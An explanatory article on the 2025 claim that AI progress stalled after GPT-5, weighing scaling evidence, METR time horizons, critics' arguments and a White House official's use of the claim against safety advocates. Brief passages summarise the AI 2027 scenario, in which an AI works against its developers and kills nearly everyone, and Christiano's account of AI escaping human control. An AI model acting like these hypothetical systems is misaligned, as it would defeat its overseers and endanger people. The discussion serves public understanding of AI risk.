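# The 2025 claim that AI had plateaued after GPT-5, and its use against AI safety advocates

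## GPT-5's release and the expectations that preceded it

The plateau claim is the view, common from August 2025, that progress in large language models had stalled or nearly so. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies train on huge amounts of text and other data. The claim spread after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its long-awaited model GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and disappointed much of its audience. Within days it had also become an argument about policy. White House officials and others used it against AI safety advocates, who argue for action against catastrophic risks from AI, because their warnings looked foolish if the models had stopped improving. Judging that argument requires knowing a few terms and what OpenAI and others had led people to expect.

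### AGI, timelines and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can, though definitions vary. OpenAI officially defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the week of the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term", as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

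A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or another AI milestone will arrive, ideally expressed as probabilities spread over years. People summarise these forecasts by their median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, or by their mode, the most likely year. The two are easy to confuse, but someone who gives 15% to the year after next, more than to any other year, might still think AGI will probably take over a decade. Their mode is two years away and their median more than ten. Short-timeline forecasters are people who give substantial probability to AGI within a few years.

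Takeoff is the speed at which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, especially by improving itself. The worry is that AI systems will do some of the research that produces better AI systems, which will then do more of the research. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of the near future, expresses this effect as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without. It also describes a possible limit. If human researchers would run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, a hundredfold multiplier would bring research to that point in about 18 to 37 days, and the rapid progress would end.

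*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. During 2027 the agents take over OpenBrain's programming and then most of its science, China steals one of the models, and researchers find signs that the newest, Agent-4, is working against them. In one ending the company races on and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other it slows down and humans stay in control. The scenario drew wide attention, with almost a million visitors to the site within weeks by the AI Futures Project's count. In May The New York Times published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*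 (2025). Vice President JD Vance also read the scenario, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

*AI 2027* never presented 2027 as a certainty. Its first footnote, which survives in an early copy, put the authors' median date for AGI somewhat later than the story's and described the story as "something like our mode". Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, told readers to treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that things would probably go slower. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wrote what it thought most likely on the large questions, then filled in details it knew to be individually improbable. Still, the year was in the title, the qualification was in a footnote, and the second sentence of the web page called the scenario "our best guess", so a hurried reader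 could understandably have missed the qualification. The authors moved it into the main text in November 2025.

### Scaling and the time horizon

Scaling means improving models by training them with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For about five years it worked so regularly that researchers spoke of scaling laws. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI raised the computing power of its training runs about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. People who knew this pattern had fairly precise expectations of what a model called GPT-5 should be.

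How much the models improved is harder to measure, because once they score near the maximum on a benchmark, a standard test of AI, it can no longer show further gains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure less limited by a maximum score, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One task, which takes people about 56 minutes, is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from a few example files.

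The researchers then set AI models the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, because the S-shaped function σ equals one half at zero. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from spring 2025. Over that period it doubled roughly every seven months.

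METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page uses GPT-5 as its example, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, not an engineer who already knows the code. METR (2026) put the error bars at about a factor of two in either direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

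### The weight of a version number

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that between the two, the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge quiz, rose from 44% to 86%, and the score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 0% to 67%. According to the article, companies from Duolingo to Morgan Stanley then built GPT-4 into their products. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, began to warn publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in the most advanced research. Much of the public alarm about AI thus rested on how large the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 seemed, so it was natural to look to GPT-5 for reasons to be more alarmed or less.

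Many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI released other models first, including GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, told Krietzberg in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* that the release disappointed people because the model, though better, fell short of what they expected from "the big version number". He would have called it GPT-4.2.

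Altman had done much to raise expectations. In March 2024, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" relative to where the company needed to get (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*). At the Aspen Ideas Festival, Altman promised "a significant leap forward" over GPT-4 but cautioned that much work remained (The Decoder, *Sam Altman says GPT-5 could be a "significant leap forward"*). By July 2025, Altman was less cautious. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast, Altman said GPT-5 had perfectly answered an emailed question that Altman could not, and said, "I felt useless relative to the AI" (Business Today, 2025, *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions*).

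The night before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. The Verge's *GPT-5 failed the hype test* also records a briefing at which he compared the model to the first iPhone with a high-resolution screen, saying one would never want to go back. Krietzberg heard Altman call it "very A.G.I.-like". At the unveiling, Altman said that talking to GPT-3 was like talking to a high school student, while talking to GPT-5 was like consulting a PhD-level expert. *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?* (Smith, 2025) contrasts this comparison with users' first impressions. The comparison invited people to test the model on anything they liked and to share screenshots when it failed easy questions.

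### The launch

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 by livestream on 7 August 2025. Some bar charts in the presentation misled viewers. Altman later blamed human error by exhausted staff, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Talks GPT-5 Launch Mistakes and Future Plans* (2025).

Until then, ChatGPT subscribers had picked their model from a menu, which Altman had called a "very confusing mess". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described the replacement, a software router that judged the type and difficulty of each request and sent it either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before it answers. Paying users could still select the reasoning model themselves, or prompt it by typing something like "think hard about this", while everyone else depended on the router. Free users who reached their usage limit were switched to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. On the day of its release,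 GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT.

Various complaints piled up over the weekend. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner. "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning," one wrote on Reddit, as quoted by Roytburg (2025) in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. Developers reported worse performance. Others resented losing control over which model they got, and could not tell which one had produced an answer. The router also had bugs. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded an AI sales company, told Goldman that routing felt like magic when it worked and felt broken when it missed. When the router sent a hard question to the cheap model, the user experienced that model's answer as GPT-5's.

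According to Futurism, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within about a day. Over the following week, it repaired the router and raised the limits on its reasoning models. A week after the launch, about an hour before Altman had dinner with a group of reporters in San Francisco, the company released an update meant to give GPT-5 some of GPT-4o's warmth.

At that dinner, Altman made the remark that headlines carried: "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout." This wording comes from an extract of The Verge's report on OODA Loop. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, based partly on handwritten notes taken in a loud restaurant, has "definitely" instead of "totally". In both versions, Altman was admitting that OpenAI had misjudged how people would react to suddenly losing models they relied on. He conceded nothing about what GPT-5 could do. He also said that revenue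 from OpenAI's API, which businesses use to access its models, had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the release.

### What OpenAI had built

GPT-5 was a family of models under one name, though many users took it for a single new model, trained from scratch and larger than any before it. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*, which draws on OpenAI's technical documentation, the fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3, and smaller versions of each succeeded the earlier small models.

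GPT-5 also did not continue the hundredfold pattern. Continuing it would have required about 10^27 arithmetic operations for the first and traditionally largest stage of training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in the article that such a run would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 very likely used less computation in training than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, though the exact numbers are uncertain.

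In the meantime, developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. Developers first pre-train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more computation for pre-training than for post-training. Then the techniques behind reasoning models made extra post-training unusually productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer who would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 did, if experiments are counted along with the final training run.

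Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which matters with 700 million weekly users. Epoch AI thinks running costs were probably another motive, but is unsure how much they mattered. GPT-5's design is consistent with this. Its router kept easy questions away from the expensive model, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning outperformed o3 while generating 50 to 80% less text. Altman told the reporters at dinner that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but could not offer them "because we don't have the capacity".

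## The case that AI progress had stalled

The skeptics' best argument was that the method AI companies had used to improve their models since 2020 was no longer producing worthwhile gains. This argument did not depend on GPT-5's broken router or misleading bar charts. Cal Newport, a Georgetown University computer science professor and New Yorker contributor, made the case most fully in an essay the magazine published the week after the launch.

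### Newport's argument from scaling

The story starts with a paper of January 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. If C is the computing power spent on training, and the developer picks the best model size for it, the loss L follows approximately

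L ∝ C^(−0.05)

so a run a hundred times larger cuts the loss by about a fifth. A company could now estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying for it.

The next two models seemed to confirm this. In an NPR interview, WVXU's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), Newport said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 "fell right on those curves". He thought few people listened to those who doubted that the leaps would continue, because the leaps had come.

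Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a newsletter summary of his essay, that some time after GPT-4 companies kept enlarging their models but got smaller gains in ability. Around the autumn of 2024 they turned to post-training. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and since then the industry had been tuning cars it already owned. You can get a lot of use out of a souped-up Camry, he wrote, but "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted the line in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?* and wished he had coined the metaphor himself.

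On this account, the confusing run of models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (o1, o3-mini, o3-mini-high and so on) came from tuning, which raised scores on particular benchmarks without producing the large gains in practical ability that people had come to expect. Newport therefore expected incrementally better products, not the leaps that executives' forecasts depended on. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

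The history is accurate but incomplete, and Epoch AI's account of how OpenAI trained GPT-5 agrees with much of it. But the change of method is doubtful evidence of a ceiling. Companies would also have shifted spending to post-training if it had begun to yield more per dollar while pre-training yielded as much as before, and Epoch AI's explanation is closer to this. The claim that post-training could deliver only small improvements was a forecast, and in August 2025 there was little evidence for it beyond the models already released.

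Newport's claim to NPR that progress "fell off that curve" is also ambiguous. Kaplan's curve describes loss, and does not predict what a model with lower loss will be able to do. It also has diminishing returns built in, since each further cut of a fifth in loss needs another hundredfold increase. Larger models may have stopped following the curve, or they may have followed it exactly while the reductions in loss no longer led to improvements that people noticed. Companies rarely publish the figures needed to tell which happened.

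### What GPT-5's disappointment was evidence of

Marcus had argued since his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling alone would not lead to AGI. Two days after the launch, in *GPT-5*, he treated the new model as the result of an experiment. He wrote that the industry had spent half a trillion dollars on the hypothesis that scaling would be enough, and that it was time to move on.

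GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling because OpenAI had probably not scaled it up. GPT-4.5 was the fairer test, and OpenAI's decision not to build at that scale again supports Marcus's case more than any of GPT-5's mistakes do.

Marcus's deeper argument is that neural networks, the kind of program that underlies all these models, do well on problems resembling their training data and badly on problems that differ from it, whatever their size. He says he found this defect in the networks of 1998 and that nobody has fixed it since. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess and mislabelled the parts of things in pictures. Marcus thought OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all ended up with similar models because they had run into the same defect. He wants researchers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI.

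The finding Marcus relied on most that week came from Arizona State University, where researchers trained small language models from scratch on artificial puzzles so that they would know exactly what the training data contained. They concluded that step-by-step reasoning by language models is "a brittle mirage" outside the range of their training. Marcus took this to hold for the newest and most capable models. The study's design isolates the effect well, but it leaves open how far the result applies to a system of GPT-5's size.

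Marcus defined a wall as "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others", and he acknowledged that GPT-5 might be a moderate improvement. By this definition, models can hit a wall and still get better at many things every few months. The headline version, that AI had stopped improving, was a stronger claim than the one he was defending.

Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, based his case on the product's design. In an article of 11 August 2025, which the university republished as *GPT-5*, he considered the router GPT-5's main technical innovation. Software companies had for some time built tools that prompt a model repeatedly, or pass a question among several models, until they get a reliable answer. OpenAI had now built such a tool into its own product. Rovatsos thought this "may well be an admission" that language models could not improve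 much further towards AGI. He connected routing with research from the 1990s on programs that decide how much more computation is worthwhile. A route planner, for example, might check another hundred alternatives and shorten the journey by only 5%.

Rovatsos rightly hedged all of this. OpenAI had reason to want a router for the savings alone, whether or not its best model was still improving. He also pointed to GPT-5's score of 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against a reported 44% for xAI's Grok 4. That comparison shows that OpenAI had lost its lead, but one would need the scores of earlier models to judge whether the field had slowed.

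Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, focused less on the technology than on the story told about it. In what he called naive AI futurism, people treat every release as proof of rapid progress, then use that progress to excuse whatever the current product cannot do. Karpf's *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* shows a graph that rises steeply, then zooms out to show it as the lower left corner of an S-curve, which levels off. He thought OpenAI's finances depended on investors seeing only the first graph. The company's executives said it was close to breaking even on running its models, while it planned to spend trillions of dollars on data centers.

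Karpf's point about the graphs can be made with the formula for an S-curve, K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r the rate of growth and m the midpoint in time. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly the exponential K·e^(r(t − m)). Data from that period can be used to estimate the growth rate, but not to tell whether the ceiling is low and close or high and far away. So a steep line on a chart does not show that AI will keep improving, and Karpf was right to mock people who thought it did. But one unimpressive release does not show where the curve bends either. The S-curve Karpf had in mind also describes how a new product spreads among its users, which can level off while the product itself keeps improving.

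### Four claims under one word

The word "plateau" came to cover at least four claims: that larger training runs bring smaller gains than they used to, that chatbots no longer feel better to ordinary users, that AI is not yet changing work, and that AGI is far off. Each could be true while the others were false. Marcus had mixed them in a February 2025 Fortune commentary on the failure of pure scaling. Only one piece of his evidence was about the gains from scaling, an implicit admission by OpenAI that bigger clusters and more data would not by themselves produce GPT-5. His other evidence included the payments company Klarna's retreat from its all-in bet on AI, the cancellation of the Humane AI Pin, a wearable gadget, and the hallucinations that a mathematician had found in OpenAI's Deep Research tool.

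The skeptics' best evidence on returns to scale was OpenAI's retreat from models as large as GPT-4.5 and the industry's shift to post-training. This supports the claim that pre-training had become a worse investment than post-training, but not one skeptic's stronger statement to NPR that making models bigger "has stopped working across the board".

Users' impressions of chatbots depended heavily on which model answered. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, observed that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 first at its highest reasoning setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest (cited in Willison, 2025). The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) saw the same steady, incremental improvement as in the previous two or three years and, like Licato, attributed part of the backlash to the version number.

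A reader's comment under Newport's summary shows how these impressions arose. The reader, an academic in a very specialised field, called ChatGPT terrible at nearly everything in that field, but the employer's subscription offered only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. After being urged to try GPT-5's reasoning model, the reader judged it possibly better but still full of confident nonsense. It had invented references, naming the person who asked the question as an author. The reader still had reason to complain about reliability, but the belief that nothing had changed was harder to sustain because the reader had until then been judging outdated models.

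Commentators who claimed that AI was not yet changing work cited an MIT report from that August, which found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Newport told NPR that this did not surprise him, since models hallucinate and make odd mistakes outside narrow applications. The same month, the Financial Times ran an article headlined "Is AI hitting a wall?" The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Press Coverage* lists it among reports on the findings of that Princeton project, which tests AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps using other software. Poor results from agents and pilots are good evidence about what a firm could buy in 2025, but they provide little evidence about the pace of improvement, because a firm can fail with a tool that is twice as good as last year's.

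The best-designed study of AI's effect on work was METR's, published in July 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked for an average of about five years on the large open-source projects they maintained. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

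A randomised trial is much stronger evidence than a survey of pilots, and this one showed that the programmers had misjudged how the tools affected their speed. But it tested only the tools of early 2025, before GPT-5, with people who knew their code far better than any newcomer could. METR's time horizons compare AI with people who are new to a project, so models could do well on that measure and still slow down an expert. If skilled users can misjudge a tool's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, then the public's sense in August that GPT-5 was no better is weak evidence, and so is the enthusiasm of those who loved it.

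Survey evidence partly supported the claim that AGI was far off. In *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins cited a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. But the question didn't ask when AGI would arrive, and someone can believe that scaling will fail and still expect a new idea to succeed within ten years. Marcus came close to this view. He ended the essay in which he called GPT-5 Altman's Waterloo by saying that he expected AGI to come eventually, "maybe in the next decade", which is soon by the standards of almost any earlier period in the field.

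### Skeptics on risk

Few of the people who thought AI had stalled also thought it harmless. Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter, and Hoffmann's interview for a computing journal, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, introduced him through his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, which argues that AI is on the wrong path "either technically or morally". After GPT-5, he complained that the industry had broken its promises to Congress about regulation. He also approvingly quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who had called the term AGI "a tool of obfuscation".

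Several skeptics also suspected that AGI talk was marketing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that such talk makes AI seem inevitable and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. On this view, warnings of extinction and promises of abundance serve the same companies, because both present the product as immensely powerful. Karpf made a similar complaint about "AI boomers and AI doomers", who agree only that the machines are about to arrive.

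Others were more relieved. Rovatsos hoped that a turn away from ever more complicated models might lead to AI that engineers could control with rigorous methods. Newport told NPR that a slowdown was good news for people worried about "the next five years", but that the more distant future was a different question. For the present, he worried about fraud, persuasive misinformation and the flood of AI-generated rubbish online.

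A few months later, Newport took up that more distant question impatiently in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He objected to an interview in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, described the danger without first explaining how anyone would build such an AI. Newport compared this to lecturing bioethicists on the best fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*, and said he would worry about fences when someone convinced him that cloning was close.

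The most useful reply came from a safety researcher in the comments, who agreed with Newport that language models would not lead to superintelligence and that it would not arrive within five years. The researcher asked readers to imagine tens of thousands of experts spending billions of dollars to clone a dinosaur, with the optimists expecting success in five years, the skeptics in fifteen, and some founders of the field thinking the animal might wipe out humanity. In that world, a talk about fences would make sense. Twenty years is enough time for researchers to develop several new approaches, as they had in the previous twenty. Newport's argument counts against reaching superintelligence through language models, but the safety researcher was also worried about other routes.

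The skeptics' own findings also give reasons for caution, even if no new route to progress turns up. Companies rely mostly on training to make models refuse dangerous requests. If Marcus is right that training fails to carry over to unfamiliar situations, safety training should fail there too, and a stalled model that hundreds of millions of people already use would be unreliable. Fraudsters could also still use existing models. A true plateau would give people valuable time to deal with these problems, but they might not use it.

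### Newport and Marcus in 2026

In January 2025, Altman predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Newport argued in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this had not happened outside programming. His example was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. He resolved to stop reacting to predictions and to judge AI by its "real, present capabilities".

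By spring those capabilities had grown, and METR's chart of time horizons, which put the best model at about 16 hours, had caused widespread alarm online. In *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?*, an episode of his podcast, Newport (2026) stood by his August 2025 account. He said that pre-training had hit a wall in 2024 and that companies had since concentrated on programming, where they could check answers and charge for results. They had also written elaborate harnesses, the conventional software around a model that breaks a job into steps, calls the model and checks its output. He compared AI to a river with many tributaries, and said that the companies' progress up the programming tributary did not show how far they would get up the others.

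He was now praising "great breakthroughs" and "leaps", which he attributed to post-training and harnesses. In August 2025 he had said that post-training would not bring large leaps. His analysis of where the gains came from had held up much better than his forecast of their size.

Newport described the line on the chart as flat for years and then suddenly steep, and dated the change to the turn towards post-training. But he was looking at a linear scale, on which any steady doubling looks that way. The horizon had been doubling steadily since 2019, including the years when the companies relied on pre-training. He contrasted the chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many kinds of test and on which the same models rose slowly and steadily. That supports his view that programming had advanced faster than other abilities, but it doesn't show a plateau, because the models kept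 improving across many tests.

Newport later argued that AI was changing jobs rather than eliminating them. The small business owners he interviewed used it to build rough software for their own needs, much as Newport had done in a summer job at school. By then, Altman had said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse.

Marcus changed his position less. Early in 2026, an essay on AI's sudden advance drew nearly 50 million views. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus called it "weaponized hype" and complained that it included no data on reliability. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists his April 2026 article, "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)", and a May article, written with two co-authors, on the 1,200 AI bills before American legislators and the lack of a good test for any of them.

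In September, Newport still denied that the companies could build superintelligence. "Simply scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough," wrote Newport (2026) in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, adding that even if such machines were possible, they would first require many technical innovations. He considered the idea that models would supply those innovations by improving themselves a trope from the 1960s. *紐波特質疑超級智慧路徑，焦點在AI能否自行研究* (林, 2026) reports that in November Newport named training data, scientific breakthroughs and computing power as possible limits on self-improvement. He cited a test by a group called CRUX, which gave AI agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but made little progress on the questions. When CRUX repeated the test in October with newer models, the experiments were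 better designed, but the papers' original researchers still rejected both results. The test covered only a handful of cases, and the graders knew that AI had done the work.

Newport's attitude to the companies had changed. In June he was accusing their leaders of "doom trolling", or stoking fear of their own technology (Iowa PBS, *Doom Trolling*, 2026). In September several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people, and Amodei published a letter on slowing the field down. Newport read the letter as a bid to have the government hold back competitors. In *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs* (2026), he concluded that the public was right to ask what was going on inside these firms. He wanted them investigated even though he believed they could not build the AI they were warning about.

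## The White House argument that the warnings had been proved wrong

Newport and Marcus doubted what the technology could become, while White House officials argued that the people who had warned against it had been proved wrong. On Saturday 9 August 2025, two days after GPT-5 came out, David Sacks wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host, was President Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, known in the press as the AI czar. Within a month Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, had gone further and called "imminent AGI" effectively disproved. The two men made different claims, and Sacks made the better argument, but journalists have quoted the remarks together ever since, usually as the official version of the plateau claim.

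### What Sacks wrote

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post in full. Sacks wrote that the warnings had assumed a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he said, the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, and companies kept overtaking one another with each new version, which he thought impossible once anyone had achieved a rapid takeoff. He added that models were specialising in coding, maths or personality, whereas he said the theory predicted one that was best at everything.

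If a takeoff had been under way in August 2025, one model would have been pulling ahead. None was, so there was no takeoff at that point. Sacks concluded that the warnings were wrong, but that doesn't follow, because they were mostly about a future takeoff.

Much of the rest of Sacks's argument concerned power. He counted five major American companies competing on frontier models (the most advanced ones) and called the situation "Goldilocks". He did not name the five, and *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) listed eight candidates. Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected similar models in many hands to produce a "balance of power" rather than a single AGI that turns everyone into paperclips, the stock example of a machine pursuing a trivial goal to the end. Sacks most feared an alliance of corporate and state power, and his example was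 the Twitter Files, internal documents that Elon Musk passed to journalists after buying Twitter. Sacks took them as proof that a company's content moderation could turn into government censorship, which he thought would be harder to arrange with several strong companies than with one.

He expected a large role for open models, which anyone can download and run. He estimated that they offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. China had bet heavily on them, and he wanted more American companies to release them, as Meta had done and as OpenAI had done that same week. He also expected start-ups to build specialised applications on top of the general models, spreading the profits.

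Sacks considered predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". He argued that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objective function, the goal a system works towards, and that people had to supply the context, write the prompts, check the output and repeat the process. He borrowed Srinivasan's phrase that AI is "middle-to-middle", meaning that a person begins and finishes the job.

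Sacks never wrote in the post that progress had stalled. He praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" across the leading companies, called it great engineering, and did not mention GPT-5 by name. He also warned twice that the situation could change. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) treated the post as an argument that no one model would dominate.

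The timing encouraged people to read Sacks's argument as a claim that AI progress had slowed. Transformer's weekly briefing, *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, quoted him straight after describing a popular belief that an AI slowdown was inevitable. It responded that progress was still rapid, which he had not denied. Its worry that he and others would take a "false sense of security" from the launch was better founded, because an official who already thinks the extreme warnings have been refuted has little reason to look closely at the next model.

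### Who needed a runaway leader

The forecast Sacks attacked had appeared in earlier writing about AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience, discusses at length how one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Yudkowsky had argued for a sudden version of this in a long 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, saying that a small team might leap ahead because of a few insights. Hanson expected many projects to borrow from one another and advance more or less together. The market of 2025 looked much more like Hanson's picture, and anyone who had held the small-team view ought to have conceded something to Sacks.

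*AI 2027* also has a leading company, OpenBrain, but it never gets far ahead of its rivals. In the darker ending, the humans in charge press on largely because they fear that a Chinese rival close behind will overtake them. So the scenario that many readers in 2025 had in mind depends on a close race as well as a takeoff.

Other warnings do not depend on one company pulling ahead. If developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend, five companies using similar training methods would produce five AIs with similar defects. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a fairly gradual takeoff, described such a world in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and eventually people can no longer take those decisions back. Sacks's observation that models do not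 set their own objectives does little to answer this worry, which is about goals that training instils by accident.

Misuse is another risk. A terrorist or a fraudster does not need the best model, and developers cannot withdraw open models, which Sacks welcomed, after discovering what they can do. Close competition may also make each company less willing to hold back a release for testing, since a company that delays by a few months can lose its lead.

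Sacks and many safety advocates agree that several close competitors are good news for people who mainly fear that one company or one AI will seize control. For people who mainly fear an AI race or misuse, the competition is neutral or bad news. Sacks treated these warnings as a single prediction, but his evidence addressed only the one about seizing control.

### Does clustering count against a later takeoff?

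As long as people do most of the research, competing labs hire from the same pool, buy similar chips and read the same papers, so their models should be close in capability whether or not a takeoff is coming.

A simple calculation shows how little the closeness settles. Suppose that one company is G months ahead of another and both advance at the ordinary human pace. The leader then reaches the point at which its AI multiplies the speed of research by m. The follower reaches the same point G months later. By then, the leader has added

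m × G

months' worth of ordinary progress. With a three-month lead and a multiplier of 1.5, that is four and a half months, and hardly anyone would notice. With a multiplier of 10 it is two and a half years. With 100 it is 25 years, unless the research runs into diminishing returns first. Throughout, the follower is still only three months behind on the calendar.

Benchmark scores in 2025 provided some evidence about G but almost none about m. People who expected a takeoff in 2027 and people who expected none would both have predicted clustered scores in 2025, so the scores should hardly have changed either group's views.

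The calculation leaves out copying, which gives Sacks a stronger argument than the one he made. If good ideas leak within months, a follower inherits part of what the leader's AI discovers, and the gap stays smaller than m × G. The clustering of 2025 is decent evidence that ideas did leak. Whether they would keep leaking depends on how much the leader releases, because rivals learn less from a model they never see. Diminishing returns would also help followers. If the hundredfold company took only a few weeks to discover everything it could, the follower would catch up about three months later, and the danger would lie in what the leader did in those three months.

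In September 2025, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a forecast close to Sacks's. He expected the gaps between companies to come less from the core ability of their models than from safety restrictions and how much computing power each model could use while answering. He reasoned that companies had no reason to build entirely different models for themselves and for the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long weekly surveys of AI news, reported this in *AI #132 Part 2* and thought the opposite was also possible.

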